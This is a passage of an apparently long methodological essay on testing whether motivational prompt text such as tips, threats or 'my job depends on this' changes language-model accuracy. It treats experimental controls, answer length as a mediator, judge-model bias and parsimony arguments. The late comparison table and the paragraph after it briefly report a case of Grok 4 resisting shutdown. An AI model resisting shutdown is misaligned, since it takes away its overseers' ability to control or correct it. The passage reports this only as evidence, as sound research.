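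The experiments with colons and irrelevant remarks showed that text with no motivational content can change accuracy, so one control is a **neutral sentence** of the same length as the one being tested, such as "My desk faces the street." Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) used a similar control in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Repeating the whole prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests, but padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help.

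One control is **a stake that success on the task doesn't affect**. "My job depends on tomorrow's vote" keeps most of the original prompt's words but gives the model no reason to answer better. If it works as well as the original, the effect comes from the words rather than the incentive.

Many tests of tips also asked for a perfect answer, which mixes the effect of the tip with the effect of the instruction. To separate them, the tester needs four prompts: the plain one, one that adds only the stake (such as a tip), one that adds only an effort instruction ("Take great care with this"), and one that adds both. Belotti and colleagues used the same kind of design to test payment and a request to act like a human. If the stake and the instruction work in separate ways, the gain from using both should roughly equal the sum of their separate gains.

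A test can vary the size of the stakes stated in a prompt ("My lunch depends on this" or "Ten thousand jobs depend on this") or reverse their direction ("I lose my job if you answer correctly"). None of these statements should change how the test scores an answer. Zaman and colleagues found that stating an incentive had no effect in any of the four tasks where they tried it, unless the task's actual payoffs also changed.

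The user's job may be the wrong incentive to offer. As in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the tester can instead measure how the model ranks outcomes, then promise a high-ranked outcome in one prompt and a low-ranked one in the other.

The tester can ask the model to write as someone who doesn't care whether the user keeps their job. This distinguishes any motive of the model's own from the motive of a character it is playing.

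**The model before post-training.** A base model has learned associations from text but has had little training in following requests. Testing it requires writing the question as a document for it to continue, such as a forum post followed by a reply, once with the added sentence and once without it.

With an open model, the tester can look for a direction in the activations that tracks how much is at stake, and hold the activation along it at its plain-prompt level while the model reads the full sentence. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a closely related procedure: run the model on one prompt, save its activations, copy some of them into a run on another prompt, and measure how much the output changes. The neutral sentence is a convenient source of activations if it has as many tokens as the full sentence, because every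 position then has a counterpart.

Steering alone is weaker evidence. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), adding a direction that predicts how much a model has left to write changed the length of its output, but this doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary writing.

The table lists what each explanation predicts. It splits the distributional explanation into an implied instruction, where the model treats the sentence as a request for care, and a learned association, where words about jobs make careful text more likely. "Gain" means higher accuracy than with the plain prompt, unless the row gives another comparison.

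| Control | Model's own want | Character's motive | Implied instruction | Learned association | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | All four |
| Stake unaffected by success | No gain | No gain | No gain | Some gain | All but association |
| Stake added to an effort instruction | Further gain | Further gain | Little further gain | Perhaps a further gain | Want and character |
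| Larger stake | Larger gain | Larger gain | Similar or larger gain | No steady trend | Want, character and perhaps instruction |
| Reversed stake | Loss | Loss | Loss | Some gain | All but association |
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | Better for high | Better for high, if the character shares the ranking | No difference | No difference | Want and character; instruction and association |
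| Role indifferent to the user's job | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain mostly remains | All but character |
| Fixed output length | Smaller gain if length was the route | Same | Same | Same | All four |
| Base model | Probably no gain | Gain | Little gain | Gain | Want and instruction; character and association |
| Representation of the stake blocked | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Gain mostly remains | Gain mostly remains | Want and character; instruction and association |

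Some of these predictions are less certain than others. A want could already exist in a base model, and a representation of the stake could help a model recognise an implied request. No single row separates all four explanations, so the tester has to consider the rows together.

### When longer answers are part of the effect

The sentence about the job may lead the model to write out more steps, and the extra steps may lead to more correct answers. Length is then a mediator, something the prompt changes that in turn changes the score. With A for the plain prompt, B for the prompt with the sentence, and L_A and L_B for the lengths of their answers, the total effect splits into two parts:

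effect through length = E[score with A at length L_B] − E[score with A at length L_A]

remaining effect = E[score with B at length L_B] − E[score with A at length L_B]

Nobody observes the plain prompt producing answers of length L_B, so researchers often estimate this quantity by regression. For example, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment with people, reports that one treatment lowered document quality by 4.96 points, and that 1.61 of those points, about a third, came through document length. The paper warns that this calculation assumes nothing unmeasured affects both length and quality.

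That assumption is doubtful for language models. *Re²* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered each problem 128 times. Even among answers to the same problem, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy. This doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors, since an attempt that goes wrong early may run longer.

Comparing only answers of similar length can even show an effect on accuracy where there is none. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones right. The sentence added to the prompt makes half of the answers to easy questions longer but doesn't change whether any answer is correct.

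| | Plain prompt | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to easy questions | All short | Half short, half long |
| Answers to hard questions | All long | All long |
| Accuracy over all answers | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy over long answers | 40% | 57% |

Among long answers, the sentence seems to raise accuracy by 17 points, but only because it has moved easy questions into that group. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that this kind of bias can be in either direction and of any size. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had controlled for, or selected cases by, a variable the treatment could have changed.

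Setting the answer length in advance is safer than adjusting for it afterwards. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, or allowing only the final answer. The tester can apply the same limit with and without the sentence about the job. If the sentence raises accuracy from 62 to 66 percent without a limit, but only from 58.0 to 59.2 percent with a 100-word limit, most of the gain depends on being able to write more. A limit is also an instruction and might weaken the sentence's effect in other ways, so the tester should try several limits.

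With an open model, a tester can use steering to change the length of the answers without changing the prompt. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), gentle steering made reasoning longer or shorter but changed accuracy by only about 1 percent. If the tester lengthens the plain prompt's answers this way and accuracy doesn't rise, length alone doesn't explain the prompt change's effect, though what the model writes in the extra space still may.

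None of this shows why the model wrote more. A person who badly wants to get something right may also show more working, so a gain that came through length is compatible with every explanation in the table. If the gain disappears after adjusting for length, it doesn't follow that the prompt did nothing.

### Judges and self-reports

Length needs different treatment when another model judges the answers, because the judge may reward length for its own sake. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo for either concise answers or as much detail as possible, and had a GPT-4 judge compare the results with the model's standard answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9 percent and the detailed ones 64.3 percent. They then used a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, which narrowed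 the range to 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

That adjustment is reasonable if length is mainly a bias of the judge, but it also removes any real benefit of a fuller answer. It is unreliable when the two prompts produce answers whose lengths hardly overlap, because the regression then has few answers of similar length to compare. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests prompting for shorter or longer answers in such cases.

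Recent studies disagree about how much length still biases judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models and found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most about 0.01. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

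| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |

All four judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested. The two studies' results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which vary in much more than length. Soumik's pairs are closer to what a prompt tester needs, and a tester can easily make a few dozen to check their own judge. The same check is worth doing for formatting, because four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. A prompt that produces more headings could therefore win without improving the answers.

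A model judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent judges but clearly favoured answers in one position. Judging each pair in both orders exposes this bias.

Asking the model why it did better doesn't establish the cause either, because the sentence about the job can also change its explanation. Nahum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between reported motivation and performance when models rated their motivation before the task, and 0.41 when they rated it afterward. The second correlation may be higher only because a model can judge its own finished answer. A self-report can suggest a hypothesis to test with the controls, but the tester shouldn't count it as evidence of the cause.

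### One set of results, worked through

Suppose the tester runs the controls on 500 new questions. New questions are needed because the sentence about the job did best of five appeals on the original questions, so its gain there is probably exaggerated. The table gives invented changes in accuracy, in percentage points, each with a 99 percent confidence interval of about 2.1 points either way.

| Prompt or condition | Change from the matching plain prompt |
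|---|---|
| "My job depends on this" | +4.0 |
| Neutral sentences, average | +0.3 |
| "My job depends on tomorrow's vote" | +0.5 |
| "Take great care with this" | +4.4 |
| Care instruction and job sentence together | +4.6 |
| Smaller stake / larger stake | +3.4 / +4.2 |
| Reversed stake | −2.9 |
| High-ranked / low-ranked outcome | +3.9 / +3.7 |
| Job sentence, indifferent role | +3.8 |
| Job sentence, 100-word limit | +1.2 |
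| Job sentence, base model | +0.4 |
| Job sentence, representation of the stake blocked | +3.7 |
| Detailed checklist for checking the answer | +7.5 |

The effect is real, since its interval, 1.9 to 6.1, excludes zero. Neutral sentences don't reproduce it, so adding text isn't enough to cause it. The sentence about the vote has almost no effect and the reversed stake lowers accuracy, which together are strong evidence that the effect isn't just an association with words about jobs.

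The model's own want, a character's motive and an implied instruction could each produce those results. The gain hardly changes in the indifferent role, which counts against a character's concern for the user. The gain is also about the same for outcomes the model ranks high and low, and it remains when the tester blocks the representation of the stake. Both of these results count against either kind of motive, though the blocking result is only as reliable as the tester's method of finding the representation.

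The most informative comparison is between the care instruction with and without the job sentence. If the two worked independently, together they should add about 8.4 points, but they add only 4.6. The shortfall is not a ceiling effect, because the checklist raised accuracy by 7.5 points on the same questions, which shows that the model could do better. The job sentence and the instruction therefore seem to work in largely the same way.

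The stake adds an estimated 0.2 points to the instruction, plus or minus 2.1, so the true figure could be more than half of the original effect. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change a null result still leaves possible. A tester might decide in advance to treat any change under 2 points as negligible. Collecting 40 answers per question for these two prompts, instead of 10, would narrow the uncertainty to about 1.5 points. If the estimate stayed at 0.2, the interval would run from −1.3 to 1.7, within the 2-point limit. Ruling out an effect of half a point would take many more questions.

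These results suggest that the model mostly treated "My job depends on this" as a request to be careful, which helped mainly by getting it to write out more of its working. Consistent with this, the base model, which had little training in following requests, gained almost nothing. A small motivational effect remains possible.

If high-ranked outcomes had instead raised accuracy by 4 points more than low-ranked ones in every role, with the same effort instruction in both prompts, an implied request for care would not have explained the difference. If blocking the representation of the stake had then removed that advantage, and blocking random directions had not, the tester would have had good evidence that the stake motivated the model.

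## What makes one explanation better than another

Two explanations can fit the results of even a well-controlled experiment about equally well. People then often appeal to parsimony, the preference for the explanation that assumes least. For prompt effects, they usually take that to be the explanation without motives. Researchers who study animal minds have argued about the same preference for more than a century, and several critics think it is unjustified as a general rule.

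### Morgan's Canon

Morgan proposed the best-known version in 1894, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. Under Morgan's Canon, researchers shouldn't explain an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one "lower in the psychological scale" could account for it. For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head, as if he understood how it worked. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and eventually learned to repeat the action.

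Morgan worried that people know only one kind of mind firsthand, their own. He imagined a chronometer that studies other timepieces without seeing inside them. It would assume that all of them, even clocks that run on falling weights, have a mainspring like its own.

He argued mainly from evolution. If higher faculties evolved from lower ones, some animals must have only the lower ones. A researcher therefore needs a good reason to credit a particular animal with a higher faculty.

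Morgan didn't base his Canon on simplicity. He accepted that it often seems simpler to credit a clever animal with reasoning, as one would a person, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than long erosion by a river, but it would be wrong. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* calls it a misrepresentation to treat the Canon as a rule of simplicity, though many psychologists still do.

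In a later edition, Morgan allowed researchers to explain an action by a higher process if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. The emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude are evidence of this kind. They make it reasonable to consider desperation as part of an explanation of Claude's behaviour, although they don't show that desperation explains any particular prompt effect.

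It is less clear whether Morgan's evolutionary argument applies to language models. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace it to two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Training resembles evolution in that it strengthens whatever improves a model's predictions or earns it reward. Representing what people want helps a model predict what they will write, so training probably produces such representations. It is less obvious what a model would gain from having wants of its own. This somewhat favors the character explanation over the motivational one, but not decisively, because something that worked like a desire to succeed might also earn more reward in post-training.

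### Why "lower" need not mean simpler or likelier

Sober objects in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that a general preference for lower explanations needs evidence. A basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But without looking inside or knowing something about baskets, nobody can say whether it is more likely to contain exactly one apple or exactly two. Similarly, "the model follows instructions" is at least as probable as "the model follows instructions and wants money", but this doesn't show that a model that follows instructions is more likely to lack a desire for money than to have one.

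Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes this as the difference between a razor of silence and a razor of denial. If instruction following fully explains why a $200 tip lengthens an answer, we don't need to mention a desire for money, but it doesn't follow that the model has no such desire.

The 2009 version of Sober's argument also questions whether lower explanations are simpler. Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters, the quantities they set to fit the data. The Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, estimates how well a statistical model will predict new data:

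AIC score = log P(data | the model with its best-fitting parameters) − k

In this version, a higher score is better. Each of the k parameters costs one point, whether it describes a reflex or a belief.

Sober applies this to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee could take food near a dominant one. It tended to choose food that the dominant chimpanzee couldn't see, or hadn't seen anyone hide. The "higher" explanation is that the low-ranking animal forms beliefs about what the other has seen. This needs two parameters, the chances of taking food that the other has seen and food that it hasn't. A "lower" explanation needs a separate pair for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant animal's presence when the food was hidden. That makes six parameters, so the higher explanation may be the simpler one. The lower explanation scores better only if it makes the data more than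 e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

However, *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that this use of AIC fails to answer the sceptics' main objection, the "logical problem". Sober also accepts that different kinds of parsimony can conflict, since a single mind-reading process covers more experiments but may be more complicated than any one of the rules it replaces.

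The same could happen with prompts. Suppose tips, threats, praise and three other kinds of stake all raised accuracy by about four points. A desire for the user's approval could explain all six gains with one parameter, while six unrelated associations would need six, so the motive would be the more parsimonious explanation. But a single habit of treating any stake as a request for care would also need only one parameter, so counting parameters couldn't show whether the desire or the habit was the better explanation. In the actual experiments, researchers found no such common gain.

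In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes between accepting the lower explanation by default and withholding judgement until evidence rules that explanation out. He rejects both rules because they guard only against overestimating animals, and researchers can also underestimate them. For decades, researchers could have explained how honeybees find food by the scent on returning bees. Karl von Frisch kept investigating and showed that bees communicate the location by dancing.

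Fitzpatrick also argues that an explanation accepted by default gets too little scrutiny, as he thinks happened with associative learning. He proposes "Evidentialism" instead, which endorses an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether they are higher or lower. Under this rule, someone who attributes the effect of a tip to learned associations has as much to prove as someone who attributes it to a desire for money.

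Parsimony can still be useful when it stands for a more specific claim. *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) treats claims of parsimony as claims that one explanation is more plausible given background theory. For language models, that background is mostly what people know about training. Instruction following is a plausible assumption because developers deliberately train models to do it, not because it ranks low on a psychological scale.

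### Measuring models against an idealised human

The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of a bias called "anthropofabulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that it combines judging animals by human standards with an exaggerated idea of human intelligence. As a result, an animal can fail a test that many people would also fail.

Tests of emotional prompts carry this risk. Li and colleagues noted that emotional appeals don't simply improve reasoning in people, so a model with humanlike motives might not reason better after reading that someone's career was at stake. The absence of a gain is strong evidence against the advice to use emotional prompts, but weaker evidence that the model lacks anything like a human motive.

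*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) identifies two errors that lead people to underrate language models. One is "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, researchers can ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to the sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

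The same error is possible with incentives. For example, the limit on answer length in the puzzle experiment by Belotti and colleagues could have hidden a benefit of the bonus.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other error "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a model's ability because it works differently from a person's. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add even if no human uses that method, while a model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't add in general.

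Millière and Rathkopf write about abilities, but their point extends to motives. It would be a mistake to deny that a model wants something merely because it has no hormones or fatigue. The relevant test is whether a single internal state responds to many kinds of stakes and affects many kinds of work. Millière and Rathkopf don't suggest giving models the benefit of the doubt either, and they quote Sober's earlier remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

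### How probability penalises vague explanations

Bayes' rule gives one kind of simplicity an exact meaning. For two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

The prior odds compare how plausible the hypotheses were before the experiment, and the last term, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable each hypothesis made the result. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible results must add up to 1. A hypothesis that spreads its probability over many results therefore assigns little to each, and gains less support when one of them occurs.

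Suppose researchers add a stake to a prompt that already asks for careful work, and accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Someone who believes that prompts motivate models expected a true gain between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. Someone else expected the stake to matter little, and their prediction for the true gain was a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point.

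Under the narrow hypothesis, measurement error adds to the spread of the true gain. The observed gain should therefore have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and its probability density at 0.2 is

[1 / √(2π × 1.25)] × exp(−0.2² / (2 × 1.25)) ≈ 0.351

The wide hypothesis has a density of only 0.1 at each possible true gain, because it covers ten points. Its density at the observed gain is slightly lower still, since the result is close to the edge of the range:

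0.1 × Φ(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.066

Φ(z) is again the share of a normal distribution below z. The ratio is 0.351 / 0.066, so the data favour the narrow hypothesis by about 5 to 1. A gain of 0.2 points is compatible with the wide hypothesis, which loses support only because it also allowed for gains of 3, 6 or 9 points.

The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

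| Change to the example | Which hypothesis the data favour |
|---|---|
| None | Narrow, 5.4 to 1 |
| Wide hypothesis covers 0 to 20 points | Narrow, 10.7 to 1 |
| Wide hypothesis covers 0 to 5 points | Narrow, 2.7 to 1 |
| Wide hypothesis covers 0 to 2 points | Narrow, 1.1 to 1 |
| Wide hypothesis covers 0 to 1 point | Wide, 1.7 to 1 |
| Narrow hypothesis has a standard deviation of 3 | Narrow, 2.0 to 1 |
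| Standard error is 0.1 | Narrow, 4.0 to 1 |
| Observed gain is 4 points | Wide, about 170 to 1 |

Researchers need to choose the range of gains a hypothesis predicts before they see the result. Otherwise, anyone can rescue the motivational hypothesis by deciding afterwards that motivation would add only a fraction of a point. A more precise measurement doesn't help much, because both hypotheses allow a true gain of 0.2 points.

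Prior odds matter too. Someone who initially thought the wide hypothesis ten times as likely as the narrow one should still favour the wide one after this result, by nearly 2 to 1. Sober suggests that Morgan's Canon, in these terms, is a claim about prior odds. The penalty for vagueness comes from the likelihoods instead, and it applies equally to higher and lower explanations.

The calculation also compares only effect sizes. A gain of four points would count against the narrow hypothesis, but it could come from a motive or from an instruction that the stake implies.

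### Agents, devices and short descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used the same method in *Agents and Devices* to decide when it makes sense to describe something as having a goal. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" description is a rule that determines each move from the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. Under an "agent" description, one balloon is the goal and the triangle usually takes the best route towards it.

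Orseau and colleagues gave the two kinds of description equal prior odds. They then averaged over all the rules and all the goals to find how probable each kind made the observed moves:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The device description was favoured by more than 200 million to 1 when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent description by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon.

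In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a fixed goal, the agent description did much worse than the device description. It did much better once Orseau and colleagues let the goal change, even though each change carried a penalty in probability. A change of goal can therefore be a good explanation despite the penalty. A similar penalty should apply when someone decides that a model wanted the money when a tip worked, and resented the pressure when a threat didn't.

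The probabilities also only compare the two descriptions with each other. When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a 92 percent probability that it was a device, although neither description predicted its moves well. Similarly, evidence against a motive can make a rival explanation look strong even if that explanation also predicts the behavior poorly.

A high probability for "agent" also doesn't show that a system wants anything. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's parameters, even if the network only reacts to the position on the board.

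Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, propose looking for the most parsimonious explanation of what language models do. They define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of a model's output from its input, such as whether it will get stuck repeating itself. The best rule minimises

length of the rule + α × remaining uncertainty about the output

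They measure both parts in bits, and α sets how much the outputs count. In an invented example, half of 1,000 answers are long and half are short. Without a rule, recording the length of each answer takes 1 bit, or 1,000 bits in total. A 50-bit rule, "answers are long when the prompt asks for care", predicts the length correctly 90 percent of the time, leaving 0.47 bits of uncertainty per answer. With α set to 1,000, the total is about 519 bits. Twenty special rules of 50 bits each might be right 95 percent of the time, but their total would be 1,000 + 286 = 1,286 bits, more than with no rule.

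Holtzman and colleagues point out that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, a copy of the model predicts it perfectly but explains nothing. They want rules that also work in new contexts, so that people can predict where a model will be useful and where it will fail.

### When "it is only statistics" explains too much

No experiment on prompts could disprove the claim that "it is only statistics", which people often use to dismiss talk of a model's motives. The claim is true whether offering the model a tip helps, hurts or does nothing.

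Under Bayes' rule, an explanation that spreads its probability over many outcomes gets less support from the one that occurs. In the example of the added stake, suppose "only statistics" allows any change from a 40-point loss to a 40-point gain, all equally likely. Its density at the observed gain of 0.2 points is then 1/80, or about 0.013. The density was five times as high under the wide motivational hypothesis, even though that hypothesis predicted larger gains, and 28 times as high under the narrow one.

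According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of some sceptical explanations of chimpanzee behaviour object that appeals to learned behavioural rules "predict" each new finding only after its discovery, by adding another rule. Explanations of prompt effects can be extended in the same way. If offering a tip makes answers longer, one could say the model has learned to associate payment with long replies. If the tip changes nothing, one could say the association was too weak, and if accuracy falls, that the tip was a distraction. Each explanation may be true, but together they rule out no result unless someone specifies in advance which one should apply.

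More precise distributional explanations avoid this problem. The idea that models do better with familiar wording can be tested, and it failed on some tasks in experiments by Gonen and colleagues. The winter break hypothesis was also testable.

Motivational explanations can also become too flexible. After an incentive fails, someone can always argue that the reward was too small, that the model didn't believe the offer, or that it was already doing its best. Zhou and Ackerman answered the last excuse by showing that effort instructions still improved the writing. The character explanation has the same weakness if people choose the character after reading the answer.

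### Five criteria for the seven cases

An explanation must be consistent and fit the known results. A better one also correctly predicts new results and covers several kinds of prompt or model without a separate rule for each. It should add few assumptions to what people already know and fit what developers trained the model to do. The effect should remain when researchers remove other possible causes and disappear when they remove the proposed one.

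The table compares an explanation in terms of motives with its main rival in each of the seven cases. Each cell shows which one does better on the current evidence, or "Even" if neither has a clear advantage.

| Case, with the motive and its main rival | New predictions | Breadth | Few added assumptions | Fit with training | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colons and spaces: trying harder, or responding to format | Rival, on some tasks | Even | Rival | Rival | Rival |
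| Emotional appeals: caring about the user, or responding to added wording | Rival | Rival | Rival | Even | Rival |
| Tips and threats: wanting or fearing something, or reading a request or distraction | Rival | Even | Rival | Rival | Rival |
| Preferred outcomes: working for them, or following instructions | Rival for writing, motive for repeated attempts | Rival | Rival | Even | Rival for writing, otherwise untested |
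| Block towers: not caring, or a trained habit of finishing quickly | Untested | Even | Rival | Rival | Untested |
| Shutdown: wanting to survive, or unclear instructions and a habit of finishing tasks | Mostly rival | Rival | Even | Rival | Mostly rival |
| Emotion vectors: a motive, or a learned concept | Even | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival in open models, untested in Claude |

The columns don't count equally. A failed control matters more than an extra assumption, because the assumption may be true. When Belotti and colleagues offered money and changed nothing else, accuracy barely moved. That result is much better evidence against the explanation that models want money than the fact that it requires an extra assumption.

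The cases of colons and tips are rated "even" for breadth because the rival explanations aren't very unified. A format that helps one model often doesn't help another, and the effects of tips and threats seem to need two separate mechanisms, an implied request and a distraction. A single motive that explained both effects would be broader, but a desire for rewards and a fear of threats would both predict better performance.

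The shutdown case is rated "even" for added assumptions because both explanations need one. Unclear instructions alone don't explain Grok 4's resistance, so the rival explanation also assumes a trained habit of finishing tasks. The survival drive explanation needs a further assumption, even though it proposes a single cause, to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro complied even when warned that it would be wiped.

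Among the results on preferred outcomes, the repeated attempts to send bitcoin are the best evidence of a motive, because instruction-following doesn't predict that a model will try more often for some recipients than for others. To rule out caution as the cause of this difference, researchers could pick recipients that people consider equally safe and uncontroversial but that the model ranks differently.

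Both the motive explanation and the concept explanation predict the effects of steering with the emotion vectors, but the concept explanation accounts for more because the vectors also track other characters' emotions. Running a version of Berg and Kaiser's experiment on Claude would test the motive explanation better than stronger steering would.
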